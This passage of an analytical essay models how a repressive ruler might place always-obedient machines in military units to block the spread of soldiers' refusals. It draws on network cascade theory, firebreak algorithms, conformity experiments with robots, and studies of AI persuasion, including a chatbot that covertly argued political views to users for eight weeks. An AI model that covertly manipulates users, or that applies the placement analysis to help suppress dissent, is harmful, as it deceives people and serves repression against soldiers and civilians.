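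Iran's government went further on 8 January 2026, when it cut off almost all internet access during nationwide protests. The blackout lasted for weeks, compared with five days in Egypt. Security forces killed thousands of people that month. Opponents of the government said that members of the forces were refusing orders or deserting, but the forces as a whole kept carrying out the crackdown. There is no reliable count of defections during the crackdown or during the war that followed the United States and Israel's attack on Iran on 28 February.

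The evidence does not show that the blackout kept the forces together, because a blackout hides refusals from journalists and researchers as well as from other soldiers. Suppose outsiders normally learn of half of all refusals, but only one in twenty during a blackout. If the true number doubles from 100 to 200 when the blackout begins, the number of reports will fall from 50 to 10, and an observer would wrongly think that refusals had dropped sharply.

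The forces' obedience in January has other possible explanations too. Many members may have been loyal, or afraid of punishment or of what would happen to them if the government fell. The blackout began as the crackdown became much more violent, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the violence, and there was no comparable part of the force whose phones kept working. The war makes motives even harder to identify, because a soldier who abandons his post during an air raid may be refusing to serve the government or just trying to stay alive.

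Soldiers could also learn from the shutdown itself that the government is worried. When every private phone in a barracks stops working on the same evening, each soldier knows that the others have noticed too.

### Signals that everyone hears

In game theory, something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999), by the political scientist Michael Chwe, showed why common knowledge matters for risky group action. In Chwe's model, people have thresholds, as in Granovetter's, but they have to decide without first seeing what others do. They know only how willing their contacts are to act.

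Suppose four soldiers, A, B, C and D, are each willing to refuse an order if at least three of them refuse together. They are arranged in that order in a ring, and each knows only whether her two neighbours are willing. A knows that she, B and D are willing, which is enough. But B does not know about D, so if C were unwilling, B would know of only two willing soldiers and would obey. The same is true of D, who does not know about B. Since A knows nothing about C, she cannot rely on B or D to refuse, so she obeys. The others reason in the same way, so nobody refuses, even though all four are willing and each knows that enough of them are.

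The four ties could instead link A, B and C to each other and D only to C. A, B and C would then each know that all three are willing, and that the other two know it, so they could refuse together. This helps explain why the five soldiers in Harasta could act at the same moment, if they knew each other as well as soldiers in a small group usually do.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Chwe applied the idea to public ceremonies and advertising. A ceremony tells people something and lets them see that everyone else has been told. A radio broadcast can do this for thousands of people who have no ties to each other. Private messages could contain the same words, but none of the recipients would know who else had received them.

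Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), the book on coups from which Davidson took his account of soldiers' expectations, explains why coup plotters so often head for the radio station. Most officers want to avoid fighting each other and to be on the winning side, so each tries to work out which side the rest will join. Plotters who control the main broadcaster can announce that they have already won. Officers who expect their colleagues to believe the announcement have reason to go along with it, and their support makes it true. Singh calls this "making a fact". His evidence comes largely from interviews with participants in coups and attempted coups in Ghana and from a worldwide set of coup attempts. Soldiers deciding whether to fire on a crowd face a similar problem, though they have to consider the civilians in front of them as well as their colleagues.

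A broadcast also helped defeat a coup in French Algeria. On the night of 21 April 1961, paratroopers under four retired generals seized Algiers to try to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. The generals had the support of several elite regiments and controlled the city's radio station. But most of the French soldiers in Algeria were conscripts, and many had small, battery-powered transistor radios that could pick up stations in France.

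On the evening of 23 April, de Gaulle mocked the plotters on radio and television and forbade every French soldier to carry out their orders. In the following days, conscripts in many units worked slowly, stayed in their barracks or refused to obey officers who supported the coup, and some locked their officers up. The coup collapsed on the night of 25 April, and French newspapers called this a victory for the transistor radio.

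The plotters controlled much of the chain of command above these conscripts, so de Gaulle spoke to them directly. Until then, a conscript who disliked the coup had to guess what men in other barracks would do. After the speech, he knew they had heard the same order, and that they knew he had heard it too. He could also tell himself he was obeying the president, which made refusing his own officer less dangerous.

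The speech was one of several causes. Most conscripts wanted to finish their service and go home, and had little sympathy for a coup that would prolong the war. Some had resisted before de Gaulle spoke. Several senior commanders had also hesitated to join the plotters, and might have stayed out anyway. The broadcast probably turned widespread reluctance into open refusal sooner than word of mouth would have, but nobody can say how the coup would have ended without it.

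Algiers was unusual because the national broadcaster supported those who refused. A government repressing its own population normally controls the main stations and can use them to tell soldiers that everyone else is obeying. But it cannot control who reacts to a broadcast, or how, as Admiral Godfrey learned after his radio threat in 1946.

A firebreak between units would have made little difference in Algeria, because the conscripts all heard the president on the radio at the same time. They would still have heard him if the plotters had cut every telephone line between barracks or put a machine at every switchboard. To prevent that, the plotters would have had to jam the French stations or collect the radios, and collecting them would have shown every conscript that his officers were keeping something from him.

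## Position against numbers

Unlike jamming a radio station, building a firebreak out of machines requires knowing who knows whom, because a machine that never refuses affects only the people in contact with it. The number of machines a ruler needs therefore depends on where they are placed. The simplest case is a ruler who places them without regard to position.

### Blocking positions at random

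Ruan and colleagues took Watts's model, in which people act once a certain fraction of their contacts have, and turned a random share of the nodes into blocked nodes. Let z be the average number of contacts, φ the threshold and r the share of blocked nodes. In a very large random network, one refuser can no longer set off a large cascade once r reaches the value that satisfies

(1 − r) × e^(−z) × Σ z^k / (k − 2)! = z

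The sum runs over whole numbers k from 2 up to 1/φ. It covers the people with so few contacts that one contact's refusal is enough to make them refuse too.

Suppose people have four contacts on average and a threshold of 0.2. The sum from k = 2 to k = 5 is 16 + 64 + 128 + 170.7, or about 378.7. Multiplying by e^(−4) gives 6.94. So 1 − r must equal 4/6.94, or 0.58, which makes r about 42%. With no positions blocked, each tie from a refuser leads on average to 1.73 new ties along which refusal can continue, and blocking 42% of positions reduces that number to one.

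The answer depends heavily on how many contacts people have. With an average of five, the same formula gives about 25%. With six, a ruler needs no blocked nodes, because one refuser is too small a share of most people's contacts to start a large cascade.

A force with many contacts is still not safe, since people can also refuse for reasons of their own. Ruan and colleagues included this in simulations of 10,000 people with an average of seven contacts and a threshold of 0.2. Each person who was not blocked had a 0.0005 chance per time step of acting spontaneously. All of these people eventually acted, so blocking others could change only the speed. When few people were blocked, spontaneous actions soon set off a rapid cascade. When around 70% were blocked, the spread was slow and driven mostly by people acting on their own. The unblocked people still formed a connected network at that point,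 and would have until about 86% were blocked.

Random placement would therefore take something close to the large automated force that a firebreak is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Two barracks and a bridge

Position matters much more in an army made of tight units than in a random network.

Suppose barracks A and B each house ten soldiers, and soldiers in the same barracks all know each other. Each barracks has three liaisons, who also know all three liaisons in the other. Everyone refuses once two of their contacts have, and everyone in A has already refused. B's liaisons each see three refusals, so they refuse, and the other seven soldiers in B follow them.

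If machines replace two of A's liaisons, each of B's liaisons sees only one refusal, and all of B keeps obeying. Replacing two of B's liaisons instead works almost as well. The remaining human liaison sees three refusals and joins in, but the rest of B sees only her refuse and keeps obeying. Replacing one liaison on each side doesn't stop the spread. B's two remaining human liaisons each see two refusals and refuse, and the rest of B then sees two refusals and does the same.

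There are 190 ways to choose two positions out of 20. Three of these pairs consist of two of A's liaisons and three consist of two of B's, so a random pair protects B in 6 of the 190 cases, or about 3%. Seven machines in random positions would still fail slightly more often than not. Eight would succeed about 60% of the time, but the ruler would have automated two fifths of the two barracks combined.

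The advantage of choosing positions over assigning them at random grows with the size of the units. If each barracks held a hundred soldiers with the same three liaisons, the same two machines would be enough, but only 6 of the 19,900 possible pairs of positions would work. The number of machines needed depends on the connections between the barracks, however many soldiers each one holds. This is the strongest argument for the firebreak idea, and it relies only on counting.

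The example also shows how easily the machines can become unnecessary. If only one soldier in A knew one soldier in B, nobody in B would see two refusals from outside, and B would need no machine. B might also need no machine if soldiers respond to the fraction of their contacts who have refused. Each of B's liaisons has twelve contacts, nine in B and three in A, so even if everyone in A refused, that would be only a quarter of a liaison's contacts.

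| Share of contacts who must refuse first | Machines needed among A's liaisons |
|---|---|
| More than 1/4 | None |
| More than 1/6, up to 1/4 | One |
| More than 1/12, up to 1/6 | Two |
| 1/12 or less | Three |

These figures assume that soldiers count a machine as a contact who is still obeying, which they may not.

In barracks of a hundred, each liaison would have 102 contacts, and B would hold without help unless its soldiers' thresholds were below about 3%. Two machines seem to achieve the most in large, tight units if thresholds are absolute, but those units hardly need machines if thresholds are fractional. A ruler who does not know which kind of threshold his soldiers have cannot tell whether a firebreak between two such units would be decisive or pointless.

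Public news can remove all the protection the machines provide. Suppose everyone in B hears on the radio that A has refused, and that this counts as one of the two exposures they need. Each of them then needs only one more, so the complex contagion behaves like a simple one. With two of A's liaisons replaced, each of B's liaisons still sees one refusal, so all three refuse and the rest follow. Refusal spreads the same way between the barracks joined by a single tie. Replacing A's third liaison with a machine would restore the protection, but only until somebody in B refused for a reason of their own.

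### The best-connected people

A ruler who knew little about bridges might put machines where people have the most contacts, which can work very well against simple contagion. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, simulated a disease that people could catch again after recovering, on two networks with an average of six contacts per person. In the first, most people had close to six contacts. The disease died out once about 39% of people were immune, and choosing the best-connected people was no better than choosing at random. The second network had a few hubs, people with a very large number of contacts. Immunizing the best-connected 16% of this network was enough to eradicate the disease, while random immunization would have to cover everyone in a very large population.

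Hubs matter because they both catch and spread a disease easily. Someone with 50 contacts is about ten times as exposed as someone with five, and can then infect ten times as many people. Immunizing the hub removes both effects.

Fractional thresholds change this, because a hub needs to see many more refusals than someone with few contacts. Early in a cascade the hub is therefore still obeying, as a machine in that position would be. Later, a human hub who gave way would influence 50 people at once, whereas a machine would remain an obeying contact for each of them. Which effect matters more depends on the rest of the network, so there is no general rule about whether hubs are the right people to replace.

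In the two barracks, the six liaisons have twelve contacts each and everyone else has nine. A ruler who replaced two of these six best-connected soldiers at random would pick a working pair in 6 cases out of 15, or 40%. That is far better than 3%, but it still fails more often than it works, because the ruler cannot tell from the number of contacts who is on which side of the bridge.

Even for simple contagion, the best spreaders are not always the best people to immunize. In *Immunization and targeted destruction of networks using explosive percolation*, Clusella, Grassberger and colleagues (2016) point out that someone in a densely connected core is usually a good spreader, but immunizing them does very little to block an infection because it can easily spread around them. Their method starts with everyone immune, then repeatedly takes a random sample of people and removes immunity from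 the one whose immunity matters least. The score for choosing that person reflects their own contacts and the size of the cluster of susceptible people they would join together.

In tests on random networks of a million people with 3.5 contacts each on average, the method broke the network into small fragments by immunizing about 18% of people, chosen for their positions. Immunizing people at random would have required about 71%.

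That result shows roughly how much position matters when there are no barracks. A contagion that travels along ties cannot cross from one fragment to another, so 18% would also be enough to stop large cascades of refusal in such a network, and a smaller share might be enough. For the same network and a threshold of one fifth, Ruan and colleagues' formula gives about 47% when the machines are placed at random. Good placement therefore cuts the number of machines by more than half, but 18% of an army is still a very large automated force. The example of the two barracks needed so few machines because the bridge between them was narrow.

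Measures designed for complex contagion might do better than counting contacts. Tschofenig and Guilbeault note that standard centrality measures tend to predict complex contagion poorly because they follow chains of single ties. Guilbeault and Centola proposed an alternative, complex centrality, which follows chains of bridges wide enough to provide reinforcement at every step. In *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, they compared it with five older measures on 74 friendship networks of American adolescents. They were looking for the best people to start a behaviour such as wearing a face mask. Given what Clusella and colleagues found about spreaders and blockers, the same people may not be the best ones to block.

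### Searching for the right positions

With 20 soldiers, it is easy to check all 190 pairs. The task grows quickly with the size of the network, and computer scientists have studied its rate of growth.

*The Firebreak Problem* (Barnetson, Burgess and colleagues, 2020) defines the basic version. A fire starts at a known node and spreads to every node it can reach. Given k and t, the problem is to decide whether k blockers, placed anywhere but on the starting node, can cut off at least t of the other nodes from the fire.

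They prove that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large family of problems for which no known method is fast in every case. It remains NP-complete on two quite simple types of network. One consists of a group who all know each other, plus outsiders who know only members of that group. The other consists of two groups, where every tie connects a member of one group to a member of the other.

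Other cases are easy:

- If there are enough blockers to cover all of the starting node's contacts, placing them there cuts off everyone else.
- If the network is close to a tree, in a precise sense called bounded treewidth, the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of nodes.
- If nobody has more than some fixed number of contacts, trying every possible placement takes a time that mathematicians count as manageable.

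The third of these is less helpful than it sounds. In a network of 1,000 people, each with at most ten contacts, a computer can quickly check the roughly 166 million ways to place three blockers. With nine blockers there are more than 10^21 placements, and a ruler would need a faster method than checking them all.

The version in which planners cut links is hard too. Demange, Di Fonso and colleagues (2021) studied it for real wildfires in *A graph theoretical approach to the firebreak locating problem*. In their model, each area has its own value and chance of catching fire, and the planner has a budget for clearing strips of land between areas. They proved that finding the best strips is hard even on a flat map where no area borders more than four others and fire always spreads across an uncleared border. They also found an efficient method for some cases in which the links between areas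 form a tree, a network with no loops.

The solution to the Firebreak problem is to block all three of A's liaisons, which cuts B off from A completely. But refusal may spread differently from fire. If everyone needs to see two refusals before refusing, blocking two liaisons is enough. A ruler who cut links instead would have to cut six of the nine between the barracks. This kind of spread, called complex contagion, can therefore take fewer blockers to stop than fire does. It also makes the search for blockers more complicated, because the value of each depends on which others are in place. For example, one machine among A's liaisons achieves nothing by itself, but adding a second protects the whole of B.

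In *Inhibiting diffusion of complex contagions in social networks*, Kuhlman and colleagues (2015) studied this harder search, looking for a small set of critical nodes whose removal would do most to limit a contagion when people need several exposures. They proved that no efficient method can guarantee an answer within any fixed factor of the best one, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently. They also developed two heuristics, practical methods that come with no guarantee, as *Complex Contagions* reports. On three online social networks, the heuristics clearly outperformed five existing methods.

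That combination is common in this field, and it means that computational hardness is weak protection against a ruler with a good map. A proof of hardness shows that any fast method will fail on some networks, but a particular army's network may not be one of them, and a fairly good firebreak may be enough for the ruler.

If soldiers can return to duty, some questions become even harder for a ruler to answer, such as what is the smallest group of refusers who could keep each other refusing indefinitely. In *Finding Nontrivial Minimum Fixed Points in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a model in which people stop when too few of their contacts are still taking part. They proved that, under the same assumption about NP-complete problems, no efficient method can guarantee an answer even close to the true minimum. Here too, their heuristics performed well on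 real networks.

Harris and Topaz also ask how a planner could make an institution pass their test, in which no k people can recruit even one more. The planner can reduce the pressure on individuals or weaken members' influence on each other, and wants the cheapest mixture. This question does have an easy answer, because the test can be applied to each person separately, without tracing a cascade. The problem is therefore convex, meaning that a computer can improve a solution step by step without getting stuck at one that only looks best. But neither barracks would pass the test for k = 2, since any two refusers in a barracks would recruit the other eight soldiers. Making them pass would mean loosening the ties inside each barracks, not just the bridge between them.

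In *Intervention Problems in the Linear Threshold Model*, Como, Durand and Fagnani (2026) study the opposite problem, how a planner can lower people's thresholds so that everyone adopts a behaviour with the least intervention. They show that this reduces to choosing the order in which people join. Each person gets some support from those who joined earlier, and the planner has to make up any shortfall. The planner needs the order that requires the least intervention, but ten people can join in more than 3.6 million orders, and the general problem is NP-complete. Como and colleagues also note that cohesiveness, the property in Morris's theorem that determines where a cascade stops, is hard to compute. A ruler could therefore also have trouble working out which of his units would hold without machines.

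### What a ruler would have to know

All these calculations assume that the planner knows the network, everyone's threshold and where refusal will begin. For the two barracks, we can work out what happens when the planner is slightly wrong about one of these.

Suppose machines have replaced two of A's liaisons, and the ruler's map has missed one friendship between the barracks. The map shows 91 pairs of soldiers, one from each side, who do not know each other. In 21 of these pairs, one of A's seven other soldiers is matched with one of B's three liaisons. If the missed friendship is one of those 21, that liaison sees two refusals and refuses. B's other two liaisons then see two refusals as well, and refusal spreads through all of B. If the ruler was equally likely to miss any of the 91, a single mistake has a 23% chance of defeating the firebreak. The true risk could be higher, because a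 soldier in A who often spends time with the liaisons is more likely than others to have met their friends in B.

A mistake about one person's threshold can do the same damage. If any of B's three liaisons would refuse after seeing just one refusal, she refuses and the other two follow. If one soldier in ten has a threshold that low and the ruler cannot tell which, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three liaisons does. Thresholds are probably also harder to discover than friendships. Other people can see who eats with whom, but a soldier may not know how many refusals it would take to change her own mind, and if she does know, she has good reason to hide it.

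Even with correct information, two machines may only delay the spread of defection, because each of B's liaisons still sees one refusal. If each has the same 1% chance per day of following it as the brother in the earlier example, the chance that at least one does within 30 days is about 60%, and the rest then follow. Three machines would remove this risk by leaving no human tie between the barracks. In this example, a ruler who wanted a margin for error would need 50% more machines, and a single missed tie would still leave some risk of the same slow failure.

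A ruler saves the most machines by knowing where refusal will begin. An army might have ten barracks in a row, each joined to the next by a bridge of the same kind, with different soldiers as liaisons at each end. If the ruler knows that refusal will begin in the first barracks, two machines on the first bridge protect the other nine barracks. If it could begin anywhere and he wants to confine it to roughly one barracks, he needs two machines on each of the nine bridges, or 18 among 100 positions. With only two machines, he could protect about half the force by putting them on the middle bridge.

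How much these errors would matter in a real network is less clear, because the published evidence is mixed. Harris and Topaz observe that large organizations often lack the detailed information their exact test requires, which covers the influence of every member on every other. But Cianfanelli, Messina and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Interventions on the Linear Threshold Model in Large-Scale Networks* that a planner may not need a map of the network. Their planner knows only statistics, such as how many people have a given number of contacts and a given threshold. The planner decides what share of each type of person to influence, then picks individuals of that type at random.

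In a test on a map of the western United States power grid, with 4,941 nodes, their plans for getting at least 70% of nodes to adopt cost about 25% less than those from an earlier method that used the exact network. The mathematical guarantee covers only random networks, but the plans also worked on real ones.

This is the best evidence that incomplete knowledge doesn't have to ruin an intervention. However, Cianfanelli and colleagues lower thresholds to spread a behaviour across most of a network. Their planner can influence many people a little, and mistakes about individuals tend to average out. A firebreak depends on a few exact positions. In the two barracks, the ruler would know from statistics that six soldiers have twelve contacts, but choosing two of those six at random works only 40% of the time.

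Epidemiologists can also work without a map of the network by picking people at random and immunizing one of each person's contacts. This method relies on the friendship paradox, which is that a person's friends have, on average, more friends than the person does. Lee and Jo (2026) explain in *Friendship paradoxes in networks* that someone with many contacts appears on many people's lists, so a random tie leads to someone who has, on average, the mean number of contacts plus the variance divided by the mean. If half of a population has five contacts and half has fifteen, the mean is 10 and the variance is 25, so a random tie leads to someone with 12.5 contacts on average.

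In tight units of equal size, this shortcut gains very little because everyone has a similar number of contacts. In the two barracks, following a random tie leads to a liaison 36% of the time, compared with 30% for picking a soldier at random.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Immunization on Temporal Higher-Order Networks*, measured the value of partial knowledge in a model somewhat closer to how refusal spreads. People meet in pairs and threes that constantly form and dissolve. In a group of three, the third person can catch the contagion from the group only if both of the others already have it. Han and colleagues compared a planner who knows how active everyone is with one who has only a sample of people, each of whom names one person they have met. The planner with the sample did much better than random immunization but worse than the planner who knew everyone's activity. They found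 the same pattern using records of real face-to-face contacts.

Timing also mattered. Immunizing a random third of the population ended the contagion if few people had it at that moment, but not if many did. The required share rose markedly the longer the planner waited. Early on, it was best to immunize the people who met most often in pairs. Once the contagion was common, it was better to immunize those who spent the most time in groups of three, because by then many groups contained two carriers.

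If refusal behaves in a similar way, machines that were well placed before a crisis may be badly placed a week into it. The ruler would have to move them while units were already refusing, using a map of soldiers' friendships from before the crisis. By then some of those friendships would have ended, and soldiers who had never met might be standing together in the same square.

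## Whether soldiers count a machine as one of their own

Ruan and colleagues assume that people count a blocked node as a contact who is still obeying. But a soldier might give a robot no more attention than she gives a truck.

### Counted or ignored

Suppose a soldier has ten close contacts and will refuse orders once 30% of them, or three people, have refused. A ruler then replaces four of the ten with machines that always obey. If she counts the machines as loyal comrades, she still needs three refusals, now from the six remaining humans. If she ignores the machines, two refusals are enough, since two is more than 30% of six, so the machines have made her quicker to refuse. If her threshold is a fixed three people rather than a percentage, it stays at three whether or not she counts the machines.

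If each human contact has an independent 20% chance of refusing, a soldier's chance of seeing enough refusals is 32% before the machines arrive. It drops to 10% if she counts the machines as her own and rises slightly, to 34%, if she ignores them.

She might also give a machine some weight, but less than a person. Even a little weight can matter because refusals come in whole numbers. Once each machine counts for more than a sixth of a comrade, two refusals fall short of 30%, so she needs three.

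Whether soldiers count machines as their own can also decide whether a whole network is open to cascades. In a large random network where people have seven contacts on average and a threshold of 0.2, Watts's condition rules out large cascades from one refuser, because each tie from a refuser leads on average to only 0.57 new ties along which refusal can continue. If machines replace three in every seven people at random and nobody counts the machines, the average falls to four contacts. Each tie then leads to 1.73 new ones, as calculated earlier for such a network, and large cascades become possible.

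| How people treat the machines | Refusals the soldier needs | Chance that she sees enough | New ties per tie in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines yet | 3 of 10 | 32% | 0.57 |
| Each counts as a comrade | 3 of 6 | 10% | 0.33 |
| Each counts as half a comrade | 3 of 6 | 10% | 0.60 |
| Nobody counts them | 2 of 6 | 34% | 1.73 |

Both calculations are only illustrations, because they use round numbers and a random network, which lacks the tight units of a real force. In this network, machines that soldiers ignore make large cascades possible when they have replaced between about 18% and 85% of people. Above that range, the remaining humans have too few ties to each other for a large cascade. A ruler who automated a quarter of such a force could therefore make it less stable.

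Whether soldiers count machines as their own matters much less at a narrow bridge. In the earlier example of two barracks, machines replaced two of the three liaisons in barracks A, where everyone else had refused. Each liaison in barracks B then sees one refusal among twelve contacts (8%) if she counts the machines, and one among ten (10%) if she does not. If thresholds are absolute, this makes no difference, because she sees one refusal either way. A machine at the bridge still cuts a link even if everybody ignores it. Doubts about how soldiers see machines are therefore a bigger problem for a ruler who scatters many machines through a force than for one who puts a few at a bridge.

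### Whether people go along with machines

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. In informational conformity, people treat what others do as evidence about what is right. In normative conformity, they can see that the others are wrong but go along to fit in. In the classic test of normative conformity, in 1951, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. Participants followed the group in about a third of such trials.

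Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the test with three small humanoid robots. Of 60 adults, 20 answered alone, 20 after three people and 20 after three robots. The people led participants into errors, and 83% of the wrong answers in that condition matched the group's. The robots had no detectable effect on adults, but children aged seven to nine did follow them. With only 20 adults per condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that adults might form social bonds with adult-sized robots but not with small ones.

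Other research mostly supports this. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of how students respond to a robot's wrong answer in mathematics, reports that adults resisted robots in many earlier experiments. When researchers separated normative from informational conformity, humans had more normative influence than computers or robots, but all three had similar informational influence.

People can give a machine adviser nearly as much weight as a human one. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, asked 60 Americans to play assistant physicians choosing between two diagnoses. Each saw one symptom and up to three opinions from human or AI clinicians, and every clue was right two times in three. A perfectly rational person would give each clue a weight of 1. On average, participants gave human opinions a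 weight of 1.00, AI opinions 0.87 and their own evidence 1.41. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap to normative influence, though participants may have doubted that the AI was as accurate as the instructions claimed. In a second study, where the advisers' accuracy varied, the preference for humans disappeared.

In *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) showed 354 South Korean adults sets of four opinions on questions such as how many blue shapes a picture contained. Some participants saw the opinions under the names of well-known AI services, and the rest saw the same opinions under ordinary Korean names. People moved further towards the opinions labelled as AI, but the difference was only about 0.05 on an index where 0 means not moving and 1 means moving all the way.

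Participants who said that others often ignored or excluded them moved less towards the AI opinions, but no less towards the human ones. If soldiers respond similarly, a regime that isolates them from their comrades might make them less receptive to its machines. This is speculative, because Lee and colleagues measured exclusion in everyday life and did not test the effect of excluding people.

Several machines that agree can influence people more than one can, up to a point. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents. Groups of agents made people feel more pressure to agree and shifted their opinions further than a single agent did. But five agents had no more effect than three, and more of the people who faced five rejected the arguments and moved the other way.

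Unanimity also affects how strongly a group influences people. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI systems, each of which was right 70% of the time. People relied too heavily on unanimous panels, and a single dissenting system reduced the pressure to conform. Giving the systems a more human manner did not increase that pressure on average. Asch had likewise found that one dissenter greatly weakened a human majority's influence. Threshold models omit this effect because they treat the first refusal like any other. A row of obedient machines might influence a soldier much less once the first human beside them refuses.

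The AI advisers in these experiments offered judgments that might have been right, whereas a machine in a firebreak might simply obey orders. When a soldier sees a comrade obey an order to fire, she learns that someone who could have refused chose not to. She learns nothing from seeing a machine obey the same order if she knows it would obey any order. The informational influence of AI advisers is therefore a poor reason to expect soldiers to count an obedient robot as one of their own.

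Loyalty is probably a poor reason too. Soldiers often obey because they do not want to let their comrades down, and people seem to feel this obligation less towards software. *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* cites an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. People cooperated less when the experimenters told them that their partner was a program.

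A soldier deciding whether to defect may still have a practical reason to count machines. If they can clear a square without her and arrest her afterwards, they matter to her decision whatever she feels about them. A hundred armed robots might be able to clear a square, but ten machines at the links between two units of a hundred could not. The fewer machines a ruler uses, the more the firebreak depends on removing human ties between units.

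No published experiment appears to have tested any of this with soldiers, or with people who faced punishment for acting alone. Soldiers are probably more likely to ignore a few silent machines that only do their jobs than to count them as comrades.

### Bots inside human networks

Conformity experiments measure how machines affect the people who interact with them. A firebreak also depends on what those people's contacts do next. Shirado and Christakis (2017) studied this in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* by putting bots into networks of people.

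The researchers recruited 4,000 people online for 230 games. Each game had a network of 20 positions, and each player chose one of three colours while seeing only the colours of direct neighbours. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two neighbours had the same colour. If it succeeded, every player earned a bonus of up to $3, which shrank as time passed.

In 180 of the games, bots filled three of the 20 positions. Shirado and Christakis put them in the positions with the most neighbours, in those with the fewest, or in random ones. They also varied the bots' "noise", which was how often a bot picked a colour at random: never, 10% of the time or 30% of the time. Otherwise, a bot changed colour only to reduce clashes with its neighbours.

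Only one of the nine combinations clearly did better than the games without bots. When bots with 10% noise had the best-connected positions, 17 of 20 groups succeeded, compared with 20 of 30 groups without bots, and the median time fell from 232 to 103 seconds. Groups often got stuck when no player could reduce their own clashes by changing colour, although a solution existed for the network as a whole. Occasional random moves by well-connected bots helped break these deadlocks. They also changed how the humans played with each other, including humans with no tie to a bot.

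A machine that always obeys is more like a bot with no noise. In this game, noiseless bots in the best-connected positions made the people around them less willing to try an unpromising colour, so deadlocks lasted longer. Twelve of the 20 groups with these bots succeeded, a slightly smaller share than among groups without bots.

The effect of position is less certain than the best result suggests. The study's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, gives the result of every game. Across all nine combinations, 106 of the 180 groups with bots (59%) succeeded, compared with 67% of the groups without them. The most erratic bots in the least-connected positions had the shortest median time, 71 seconds, but six of those 20 groups never finished, and the difference from the games without bots could easily be due to chance. With only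 20 games for each combination, the positions might well rank differently if the experiment were repeated.

Shirado and Christakis also ran 20 games in which 340 other people could see which of their neighbours were bots. These groups typically took 153 seconds instead of 103, but the difference was not statistically significant. One player reported working more with the humans, assuming that the bots more or less knew what they were doing. Players had a practical reason not to ignore the bots, since a clash with a bot cost them as much money as one with a person.

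The colour game is still weak evidence about mutiny. Its players all wanted the same outcome, and the bots worked towards it too, whereas a ruler uses machines to stop soldiers from coordinating. Players succeeded by choosing different colours from their neighbours, while soldiers who refuse need their neighbours to refuse too. A soldier who refuses too early may also lose his life, whereas a player who made a bad move lost only a few seconds and perhaps a few cents.

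In a commentary on the experiment, the economist Simon Gächter compared the problem with a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag by working together, but each can be sure of a rabbit by hunting alone. He suggested testing how the effect of bots changes with the players' incentives. A stag hunt is much closer to mutiny, because refusing together may be best, refusing alone is worst, and obeying is safe.

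Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, had people play a stag hunt on a network of tight groups and on a random network. In simulations, the network of tight groups reached the better joint outcome more often than the random one, but with human players it did not. The simulated players always chose the best reply to their neighbours' last moves, and real people did not follow that rule. Threshold models of refusal assume much the same rule, so they could be wrong in the same way. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, also found that the network's shape did not significantly affect how much groups of 24 contributed to a common pool.

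Experiments on tipping points, in which a committed minority that never gives way overturns a group's convention, do not show whether soldiers would count a machine as one of their own. The minority in these experiments is trying to bring about a change, and its members pass as ordinary members of the group.

Bots may have more influence by changing who deals with whom than by setting an example. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a game about contributing to a common good. Bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised the cooperation rate from 60% to 79%, more than any other strategy they tried. These bots were designed to help people cooperate, but software that assigns shifts or patrols could be used to separate soldiers who trust each other.

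### A machine that speaks

A machine that can talk is harder to ignore, and it can give a soldier reasons to obey. In text conversations, AI now persuades people better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, elite debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 conversations. On questions of British policy, AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters, who had helped choose the topics and researched them in advance. Among people who initially opposed the position put to them, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

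AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

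These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Soldiers might have that long in barracks the night before an operation, but not while facing a crowd. The effect also faded, from 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, though that might not matter to a regime that needs its troops the next morning.

Persuasion also has to reach people. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, it covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for a single openly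 persuasive conversation.

The covert version had little chance to work, because the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people assigned to it. Even people who heard its arguments changed their minds much less than those who had the open conversation. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Soldiers cannot switch to another chatbot, and their officers could order them to sit through sessions with one that openly argues for the regime, as Syrian officers made conscripts watch Dunya TV. The soldiers would then know whose machine was talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and the users in Velez and colleagues' experiment had no reason to fear the chatbot's owner. Neither experiment tested how people respond to a machine whose owner can punish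 them.

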